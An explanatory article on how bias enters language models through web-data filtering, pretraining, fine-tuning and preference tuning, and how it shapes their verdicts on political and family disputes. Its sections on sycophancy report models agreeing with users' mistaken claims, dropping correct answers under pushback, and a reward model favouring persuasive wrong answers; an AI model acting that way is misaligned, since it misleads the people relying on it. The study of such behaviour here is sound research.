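# How bias enters language models in data, pretraining and fine-tuning, and what it does to their analysis of disputes

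## How a language model is trained, and what counts as bias in judging a dispute

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. People ask the assistants about disputes, from a row with a sister to gun control, and sometimes ask who is right. The reply may be slanted towards one side. Some of the causes lie in earlier decisions about the model's training, such as the web pages its developers kept, the example answers they trained it on and the replies they rewarded. Researchers try to trace each kind of slant to the stage that produced it. They also want to know how the reply affects the reader, since people in a quarrel are often wrong about what the other side thinks.

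### From web pages to a base model

The companies behind the best-known assistants publish little about their training data, so much of the detailed evidence comes from open models, whose makers release the data and intermediate versions along with the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such family, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, in enough detail to show who makes which decisions.

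Their main raw material was 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages stuffed with symbols, and anything that a language detector did not label English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and deleting copies cut the number to 9.7 billion. The team then used a classifier, a small program that sorts documents, to score every page for quality. They had trained it on examples they picked, with chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms as the good examples, and ordinary web text as the bad ones. Pages with the best scores could enter the training text up to seven times, while the team dropped pages with the worst scores.

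To set each topic's share of the data, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, tested them on tasks such as mathematics, code and question answering, and calculated which mix should score best. The shares of science and software rose considerably. Politics was one of the 24 topics, so this process also determined how much political text the model would read, although nobody set out to choose a political balance.

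Quality scores can also favor style over content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. About 5 to 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, went from rejected to accepted. The filters had been trained on scores from another language model, and on a sample of 100 documents human annotators gave scores 0.77 points lower than that model's, on a scale from 0 to 5. The sample came from pages whose scores had changed most after the rewrite, so the gap may not hold for ordinary pages. If one side of a dispute tends to write encyclopedic prose and the other writes angry blog posts, this kind of filter could remove many of the blog posts without detecting the opinions in them.

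Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. The people who wrote the web pages supply the material, mostly without knowing it, and the developers decide how much of each kind to include. Some pretraining text is now synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose pretraining text includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

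Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a furious letter from one side of a dispute, the likely continuation is more of the letter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a model as generally not yet suitable for specific, practical applications.

Many developers add a later pass over a smaller, higher-quality selection of text, often called mid-training, with the same next-word objective. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, 90% of the computation went to the broad web text and 10% to the later pass. Recipes differ a good deal. For example, the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Zamba, whose later pass mixed 60% old data with 40% high-quality data. Olmo 3's pass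 covered 100 billion tokens and deliberately included instructions with answers, which are also used in fine-tuning. This makes it harder to measure what fine-tuning adds by comparing a base model with its fine-tuned versions, because the base model has already been trained on some of the same kind of material.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training covers all the steps that turn a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example conversations that show the answers its developers want. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), SFT adds little raw capability and mostly shapes how a model responds. In a dispute, that includes whether the model picks a winner, whose motives it questions and what it leaves out, which together make up most of what the user gets.

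Other language models wrote many of the example answers used to train Olmo 3. They included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and, for the version that reasons at length before answering, the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. The Olmo team then removed examples whose reasoning contained an excess of Chinese characters or of "Chinese political values". The values filter was a political choice by the developers, whose list of filters includes no other country's values.

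The next stage is preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a reward model to imitate their ratings, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs.

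In RLHF, the preferences come from people. The Olmo team used DPO and got its preference pairs in other ways. For one set, it paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one and automatically marked the large model's answers as better. For another, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. People judged the model's answers at the end, when Ettinger and colleagues chose between candidate versions partly by "vibe tests", asking the model a series of questions and going by their impression of the replies.

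A further round of reinforcement learning often rewards answers that a program can check, such as a sum or working code, but no program can check who wronged whom. For open-ended chat, the Olmo team had another language model score each reply between 0 and 1, so any bias in how that model assigns blame could pass into the model being trained. The order of the stages also varies. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) last, so a bias found after SFT could come from reinforcement learning in that model, but not in one where SFT came first.

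Training is over by the time a user asks a question, but the text given to the model still affects its answer. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes this text, the input context, as what can be optimised at this stage. It includes the user's question and standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant, which the user may never see. Some assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations, so the context may already mention the user's politics or resentments before the user types anything. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much instructions alone can change an answer. They had one model, GPT-5.4, answer the same political prompts by arguing for, by arguing against, and by giving each side a short paragraph, all without changing the model's parameters.

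### Biased compared with what?

Bias here means a departure from a stated baseline. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is biased relative to the true weight. For disputes, researchers have to choose the baseline, and three are in common use.

Bias in judging a dispute can be measured against three standards. The first is the evidence, so an analysis should state the facts exactly as firmly as the evidence allows. The second is public opinion, usually measured by a survey, so a model counts as biased if its answers differ from the population's. The third is equal treatment, which means giving both sides the same space, an equally charitable reading and the same standard of proof.

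Definitions of neutrality in the literature often blend different standards. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, defines a neutral article as one that presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and avoids exaggerating fringe views. This differs from giving every view equal space, but it leaves open whether the proportion should follow the evidence or the number of supporters.

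Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has argued that the spread of public opinion is itself neutral, and they propose a more exact standard of equal treatment that can be measured. Two groups on opposite sides of an issue rate each answer, and their average approval scores are *s*₁ and *s*₂, each between 0 and 1. The standard excludes any answer that could be improved for one group without lowering the other's approval. Among the rest, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. In a made-up example, an answer that scores 0.7 with both groups beats one that scores 0.9 and 0.5 because its gap is smaller, and it beats one that scores 0.5 with both because both groups rate it higher. The standard applies only to questions of value, such as whether to have a carbon tax, and not to questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

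The climate question shows why the restriction is needed. If 30% of a country's people doubt that the climate is changing, a model held to the baseline of evidence should still say that it is, and treat the doubt as a mistake to explain. A model that matched public opinion would say that it isn't about 30% of the time. Equal treatment, in the simple sense of equal space, would give the doubters half the page. Whichever baseline a developer picks, an auditor using another can correctly report a bias. On the carbon tax, evidence can help estimate the effects on prices and emissions, but it cannot settle how much a cut in emissions is worth to people who would rather have cheap petrol.

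*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues the claim in its title and classifies ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, and taking a side and saying so. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, accepts that neutrality depends on context and has no single numerical definition, so it relies on editorial rules written by experts. That seems a sensible approach, as long as readers can see the rules.

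### Two siblings and a bill

The same baselines apply to private quarrels. In an invented example, Ruth and Daniel's mother needs a carer at home, which costs $2,000 a month. Ruth lives nearby and has given up two days of paid work a week to help. Daniel lives far away and earns twice as much. Ruth thinks Daniel should pay most of the bill, and Daniel thinks they should split it equally. Ruth is sure he wants an equal split because he thinks her help is worth nothing. In fact, he doesn't know she cut her hours, because she never told him. Her belief about his motive is a misperception, which is a false belief about what the other party to a dispute thinks, wants or did.

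Suppose the training text held many posts by worn-out carers and few by distant brothers, and the trained model had a lean towards carers. A lean consistently favours one party, country, group or position, whoever is asking. If Ruth and Daniel each typed in the same facts, both would read that Daniel should pay more, with only a grudging line at the end about the case for equal shares.

Sycophancy, by contrast, is a tilt towards whatever the user believes or did, when the case does not warrant it. A sycophantic model would tell Ruth that her brother is shirking and tell Daniel that equal shares are only fair, leaving each with an outside opinion in their favour. If Ruth is right, however, agreeing with her is not sycophantic.

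A researcher who tested the model only with Ruth's question could not tell a lean from sycophancy, since both produce a verdict for Ruth. The researcher could separate them by keeping the facts the same and changing who asks. A model can have both faults, in which case it would agree with whoever asks, but more strongly with Ruth than with Daniel.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Deference is moving towards a claim already in the prompt, and capitulation is dropping an answer already given because the user objects. The model defers if Ruth opens with "I think Daniel should pay all of it" and the verdict shifts her way. It capitulates if it gives her a balanced answer, she replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and it changes its verdict even though she has added no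 fact to the case.

An adviser with no lean and no sycophancy can still agree with each sibling, because each gives a one-sided account, meaning a description of the dispute by only one of the parties. Ruth mentions her lost wages, her brother Daniel's salary and his demand for equal shares, but leaves out that she never told him about her hours. She isn't lying, and may not have noticed that the omission matters. A fair reader of her account would conclude that Daniel is behaving badly. Daniel's account doesn't mention lost wages, and a fair reader of it might well find equal shares reasonable. The difference between the adviser's two replies doesn't show whether the adviser is biased, because the facts it received were different too. A good adviser can notice the gap in Ruth's account, ask whether Daniel knows about the hours, and make the verdict depend on the answer.

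### Putting numbers on it

Researchers often measure a tilt with a forced-choice test, in which the model must pick one of a few fixed answers, and record the probability of each. Suppose a model gives 73% to "Daniel should pay more" and 27% to "they should split it equally". The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the log-odds are about +1. Log-odds of 0 would mean the two answers were equally likely, and −1 would mean their probabilities were reversed.

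Yao and colleagues use this scale because a count of changed answers mixes up how strongly a claim pushes the model with how firmly the model held its answer to start with. A claim that lowers the log-odds by 1 will overturn an answer that started at +0.5 but not one that started at +3. A model that rarely changes its answers may just have been very confident in them at the start. The method works only on multiple-choice questions, and people don't ask for advice about their family in that format.

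Log-odds describe the model, so a researcher has to measure Ruth's beliefs to find out whether the model's analysis corrects or reinforces her misunderstanding. Before the conversation, the researcher asks Ruth how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that Daniel knows she cut her hours, and asks Daniel what he knows. Suppose Ruth answers 90%, but Daniel doesn't know. After the conversation, the researcher asks Ruth again. If she now says 40%, her error has shrunk by 50 points and the conversation has corrected her misunderstanding. If she says 97%, the conversation has reinforced it. The study also needs a comparison group who think or write about their quarrel without the AI, since people's views can shift just from going over a quarrel again.

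The equivalent in politics is to ask one party's supporters what share of the other party's supporters hold some view, then compare their guesses with a survey of the other side.

Other outcomes are easier to measure but may lead to a different conclusion. Ruth might rate the advice highly because it agreed with her. She might come away calmer and readier to apologise while still believing that Daniel knew all along, which would help the family without correcting her belief. The text of the reply is even weaker evidence, because she may not take it in when the reply flags her theory of Daniel's motives as a guess rather than repeating it as fact. The same bias can also mislead one person and help another. A model biased towards carers would probably harden Ruth's view of her brother, but if Daniel were asking, that bias might lead it to mention the unpaid work that carers often do, which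 he had missed.

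## Counting the political content of training text

A model's political lean may come from the text it learned from, so Ceron and colleagues examined the training data of three families of open models: OLMo 2, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They chose families whose training sets have little in common, so that shared files alone couldn't explain a pattern found in all three.

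### Sorting 1.4 million documents

Dolma, OLMo 2's main pretraining text, fills 22 terabytes. That is too much to classify in full, so researchers randomly sampled about 1.4 million documents from six datasets, excluding collections of program code. To check whether the samples were large enough, they sampled Dolma twice. The classifier labeled 4.1% of the first 100,000 documents left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning, compared with 4.3% and 1.6% of the next 200,000. The random choice of documents therefore matters little, but the labels could still be wrong, since the same classifier produced them both times.

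That classifier was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. It followed a short prompt to label each document left, neutral or right based on its partisan language, position and framing. The neutral label covered both non-political documents, such as cake recipes, and political articles with no evident side.

| Dataset | Training stage | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
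| Dolma | OLMo 2 pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2 mid-training | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| SFT examples | OLMo 2 supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 2 preference tuning (DPO) | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Most training text takes no political side, but among the documents that do, left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset counted. Calling this an imbalance assumes that equal shares would be balanced. The count does not measure how closely the text matches the evidence on any issue, or public opinion.

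### How much of the surplus could be error

The team tested the classifier on 4,434 articles that human annotators had already labelled, from 94 of the most visited American news outlets of 2019. Its labels matched theirs on 75% of the articles. It correctly identified about two thirds of the left-leaning articles and two thirds of the right-leaning ones, and rarely labelled one as the other. The problem is that it labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles as left and 5.5% as right, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1, which is close to Dolma's ratio of 2.8 to 1.

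Suppose a corpus held no partisan text, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5.8% of it, with the errors split between left and right as they were on the news articles. The classifier would label 4.2% of the corpus left and 1.6% right, almost exactly Dolma's figures. The headline ratio alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a corpus has more left-wing than right-wing text, or has no partisan text and was labeled by a classifier that errs toward the left.

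The classifier's errors on news don't prove that the surplus is an illusion. At those error rates, it would label 14% of a neutral corpus as left, but it labeled only about 4.3% of Dolma that way, so its error rate on Dolma must be lower. Most web pages are easier to classify than news. In a later version of the study, Ceron and colleagues grouped 30,000 neutral documents from six datasets by topic. The large groups included casual conversation, Python code, arithmetic and cancer research, and only 658 documents, about 2%, fell into the group named "Government and Elections". If the classifier mislabeled only pages of that kind, and did so at the same rate as news, errors would account for about 0.3 of the 4.3 percentage points on the left and 0.1 of the 1.5 on the right.

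That guess probably understates the classifier's errors, since politics turns up under other headings too. If the classifier instead errs on neutral web pages at a tenth of its rate on news, mistakes account for 1.3 percentage points of the left's share and 0.5 of the right's. But it also misses about a third of the partisan documents on each side, and adding those back brings the shares to 4.3% and 1.5%, close to the original figures.

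The two sides could be equal in Dolma only if the mistakes were both very common and more lopsided than they were on news. If three quarters of the flagged documents were mistakes, for instance, mistaken left labels would have to outnumber mistaken right labels by about 4.3 to 1. That seems unlikely but possible. Hand-labelling a large sample of ordinary web pages would settle the question. The team did label 200 Dolma documents by hand for another test, but chose them for their closeness to policy issues, so they provide little evidence about false alarms on other documents.

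Errors in the news proportion could not produce the 12 to 1 ratio in the SFT examples. That ratio is in doubt more because it is unclear what "left" means. In the later version, which covers Olmo 3, one common topic among the flagged SFT documents has keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful". These documents look like replies in which an assistant declines to generalise about a group of people. People disagree about whether that is left-wing politics or ordinary good manners.

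### Counting by news outlet

Ceron and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use the classifier. They counted the documents whose web address belonged to one of the 94 news outlets, grouped by the outlet's lean. In Dolma, 2,624 came from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones, a left-leaning share of 84%. After weighting to correct for the fact that 74 of the 94 outlets were classed as left-leaning, the share was 59% in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65% in Dolmino.

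The weighting is easier to follow as documents per outlet. If the other 20 outlets count as right-leaning, which reproduces the published percentages, Dolma's sample holds about 35 documents from the average left-leaning outlet and 24 from the average right-leaning one. That ratio is 1.5 to 1, well below 2.8 to 1. The correction is right if the figure of 74 left-leaning outlets is an artefact of the labelling. It may partly be one, because an outlet with thirty neutral articles, two left-leaning ones and one right-leaning one would count as left. But the model is trained on the unweighted mix, so if there really are more big left-leaning outlets, the correction removes part of what the count was meant to find. The check also covers only about 1% of the sampled documents.

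For the later version, the team replaced the classifier with two newer models and counted a document as partisan even if one model flagged it and the other called it neutral. This rule should catch more partisan text but also produce more false positives. The team classified 3.84% of Dolma 3, the pretraining text of Olmo 3, as left and 2.17% as right, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. The corpus and the classifier both changed, so either could explain the drop from 2.8 to 1. The counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile are exactly the same in both versions, so the team apparently did not reclassify those two.

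A left surplus of somewhere between 1.5 and 3 to 1 in pretraining text is about as much as all this supports.

### Newspapers and blogs

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also come from different kinds of sources. Among the 25 biggest sources of political text in Dolma, established news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 12% and 17%. The gap in news outlets is wider in Dolmino, the mid-training text, where they supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and 1% of the right-leaning ones. *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the largest left-leaning sources. *National Review* and *The Telegraph* were among the right-leaning sources in Dolma but contributed less than online communities such as FreeRepublic. Dolmino's right-leaning text included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research.

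This could matter for a dispute even if the totals were equal. A model asked to put both sides' case on immigration may have learned one side's case from newspaper columnists and the other's largely from bloggers, and could argue the first better. Ceron and colleagues didn't test for that.

The researchers also compared how the two sides frame the same subject. They grouped the partisan documents by topic and had GPT-5 summarise the main message of up to 300 documents in each group. On climate, right-leaning documents focused on economic stability, national sovereignty and doubts about rapid regulation, while left-leaning documents focused on urgency, scientific authority and fairness. On Christianity, right-leaning documents defended biblical authority, while left-leaning documents criticised abuses by churches. The two sides are thus often answering different questions, which is useful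 for an adviser to know when two people are talking past each other. GPT-5 may have a political lean of its own, which could affect the summaries. The label "right" also covers a wide range of views, including a group of documents about restoring East Asian empires.

### What filters keep

Some of this mix may come from quality filters, which favor text that resembles a chosen standard. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The filter is trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts from random web text, and then scores new pages by how much they resemble the first group. The researchers ran their version on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers.

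The filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Newspapers from counties that voted more Democratic also scored higher, but that correlation is not adjusted for other factors, and such counties also tend to be urban. Each effect was small. Scores were about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores.

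Subject and style made more difference. An opinion piece entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. People describe their quarrels with relatives in the first person, so a filter of this kind would tend to keep election columns and remove some of the family stories.

Newer filters work differently, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting experiment suggests that style still affects which text they keep. Quality filters also do not reliably remove abuse as a by-product. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a quality filter modelled on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that other filters had marked as harmful.

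Developers also use filters for toxic language, and these have biases too. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four on sentences from Common Crawl. One was a list of sexual words that developers had used to clean an earlier well-known corpus. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, this list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A list of hate terms flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about people who are not transgender, so the direction of the bias depends on the filter. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure can't be applied to the whole web, because there were only two readers and the sample deliberately included many sentences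 on which the automated systems disagreed. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports a related gap in dialect, with African American Language often underrepresented in open pretraining corpora.

### English, and mostly American arguments

The biggest exclusion, of text in languages other than English, is deliberate, as with the Olmo 3 team's language filter. The corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied are also mostly English, as is the fine-tuning data. When Ceron's team removed documents in other languages from OLMo 2's fine-tuning sets, 97% of the SFT sample and 83% of the preference data remained.

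An English-language corpus also reflects the subjects that English-language writers argue about. The test statements for the models in this study came from European voting guides, and those on foreign policy were mostly about the European Union. The pretraining documents on foreign policy were about Guantanamo, the Middle East, US trade and the war in Ukraine. A French couple arguing about the EU would get an analysis from a model trained on a great deal of text about US politics. Adding text in other languages changes the political lean but doesn't necessarily remove it, because the text in some of those languages includes a lot of state media.

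### Publishers that opt out

Website owners also influence what is collected, through a file called robots.txt that lists which automated crawlers may fetch a site's pages. Compliance is voluntary, though earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally obey. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao compared the files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. By May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with such a file disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Among the misinformation sites, the figure was 9.1%. CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, was disallowed by 48% of the reputable sites and 3% of the misinformation sites.

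Other counts from 2026 are similar in scale. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 79% of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites it tracks block CCBot. According to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, the share of top news sites blocking OpenAI at the end of 2023 ranged across countries from 20% in Mexico and Poland to 79% in the United States.

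*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers 3,668 news outlets. Among them, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. If every outlet published the same amount and every crawler obeyed the blocks, a corpus with two left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one would shift to about 1.7 to 1. It would also lose more than half its neutral articles, which is a larger change. For someone trying to understand a dispute, losing reporting that describes both sides may be worse than a shift in the balance between partisan sources.

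Nobody has yet shown this happening in a finished training set. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined only what the sites permit, and pages that a crawler copied before the ban can stay in older archives.

### Do models hold the views in their text?

To compare data with models, Ceron and colleagues needed to measure opinions in both. They put 239 policy statements to each model, such as one calling for free childcare three days a week. Each statement came in 6 wordings with 12 different instructions, and the model answered every combination 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. If *A* is the number of times it agreed and *D* the number of times it disagreed, its stance is

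*S* = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D*)

A model that agreed 1,620 times and disagreed 540 times would score 0.5, and one that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 0. The team then combined the statements into eight broad issues, giving more weight to statements the model answered consistently.

A language model classified each partisan document in the training text as supporting or opposing a policy on each issue, and the same formula turned these labels into a score for the text. On a hand-labelled sample, the model's labels were accurate on migration but only moderately so on law and order.

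Answers from the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. They opposed free-market economics and tight limits on migration, and showed no clear position on law and order. The base models' answers leaned mostly the same way but were so inconsistent that their scores were close to 0. Across models and datasets, the average correlation between the stances in the training text and those in the models' answers was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. It was 0.88 for the OLMo 2 base model and Dolma, 0.93 for the SFT model and the SFT examples, and 0.63 for Pythia and the Pile. In the later version of the paper, which includes Olmo 3, the average is 0.88.

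These correlations are high, but each is calculated from only eight points, one per issue. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.98. The issues also aren't independent. Text that favours welfare usually opposes free-market economics, so a shared tilt to the left would be enough to align most of the eight points.

The correlation also doesn't distinguish one corpus from another. The pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.97 to 0.99, so OLMo 2 would match the Pile, which its developers did not use, nearly as well as it matches Dolma. Nor does the correlation measure how far left or right a model is overall. A model could be far to the left of its training text on every issue and still score 1 if it ranked the issues in the same order and with the same spacing.

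Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more points and narrower ones: 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. A survey had already asked Americans about each case. In one, the court ruled that states could not ban large religious gatherings during the pandemic, and 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed. The researchers searched five corpora for documents on each case, had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the ruling, and put the survey's questions to eight models.

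Two versions of OLMo, the only models here whose exact pretraining text was available, correlated with that text at 0.57 and 0.63. The link is weaker than in the test on eight broad issues, but this test is more demanding. Most of the models showed no significant match with the public, Democrats or Republicans, so it is unlikely that the models simply reflect public opinion.

Again, however, a match does not show which corpus shaped a model's politics. GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other open corpora, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. Either the big corpora share most of their politics or something else produces the match. The larger Llama 3 model correlated at 0.53 with a stand-in for its training text and at 0.48 with Democratic voters, a gap that Xu and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. That model had also rated the documents, so its own political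 leaning may have affected both sides of the comparison. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora, perhaps because much of its training text was not in English.

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' views and their post-training text, whereas Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93. The difference may be due to the questions used in each study, since a set of example conversations can broadly favour minority rights and contain nothing on lethal injection.

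### From frequency to influence

A base model can only get political opinions from its training, so in a loose sense the text must be responsible for any lean it has. But counting can't show how much each part of the text contributes. Ceron's samples count every document equally, whereas models train on tokens, so a long essay has more influence than a short post. Developers may also repeat favoured pages, as the Olmo 3 team did. OLMo 2's SFT set is about 16,000 times smaller than Dolma, but it is used later in training and consists of the kind of answers the assistant is meant to give.

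A single label per document also doesn't capture everything a model can learn from the document. A left-leaning column that quotes a conservative argument at length in order to attack it still exposes the model to that argument. A document can teach a model that a view exists, how its supporters put it, or that it is correct, and counting labels doesn't distinguish between these.

These counts don't cover private quarrels. A researcher can't tell from the percentages of left and right documents whether worn-out carers like Ruth wrote more of the training text than distant brothers like Daniel, or whether it would matter if they had. To measure the effect, the researcher would have to change the share of carers' posts, retrain the model and ask it about the bill.

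## What human ratings reward, and how training can magnify it

What a model learns from ratings is easier to see than what it learns from web pages, because preference tuning trains it directly towards the answers that raters chose. If raters tend to pick answers that side with the person asking, the tuned model will tend to side with that person too, possibly much more often than the raters did. How much more often depends largely on one number that the developers set.

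### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose Ruth tells an assistant that her brother wants to split the carer's bill equally because he thinks her help is worth nothing. Answer A agrees with her. Answer B asks whether Daniel knows that she cut her hours. A rater reads both and picks one. Developers collect many such choices and fit the reward model so that its scores, written *r*, predict them as well as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952:

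P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and it equals the log-odds of a rater choosing A. If 73% of raters choose A, the gap is about 1.

Researchers call the assistant in training the policy. Without any restraint it might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy maximises

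average reward − β × KL

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the policy's own answers, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. A large β penalizes this movement heavily.

At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from B to A must gain exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. That happens when the reward gap equals β times the change in the log-odds of A over B, which gives

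new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / β)

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give Ruth either answer, and the reward gap is 1. With β at 1, the tuned model gives answer A 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 0.5, it gives A 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in favor of A are about 22,000 to 1, so a 73% majority among the raters has become a near certainty in the model.

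DPO uses the same β but no reward model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) gives the DPO loss, which falls as training raises the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. β multiplies that change in log-odds, and the product serves as the reward gap.

### Do raters reward flattery?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known case that human ratings reward sycophancy. They used HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons the AI company Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 described how the answers in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the team fitted a regression to predict the rater's choice from those differences. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same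 data.

All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

The team then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, on 266 misconceptions. A persuasive answer endorsing the misconception outscored a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The persuasive answer usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each persuasive answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything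 up.

The assistant repeated users' mistakes more often during reinforcement learning with that reward model, but less often when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 sampled answers, a method called best-of-N. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so this reward model cannot have been its only source.

Users are often right, which complicates this account. The regression held truthfulness constant, but it averaged the effect across all users, whether or not they deserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated these cases. A language model labelled each claim the user made as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable and so on, then rated each answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The study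 counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

The study covered the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. In Community Alignment, which Meta researchers helped create, annotators in five countries choose among four answers. The margins below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

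| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

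Much of the agreement that raters rewarded was appropriate, as the row for valid factual claims shows. Preferred answers were also less likely to push back against a user who was right, by 2.5 points in HH-RLHF and 4.1 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement.

I think that's right about the simple story.

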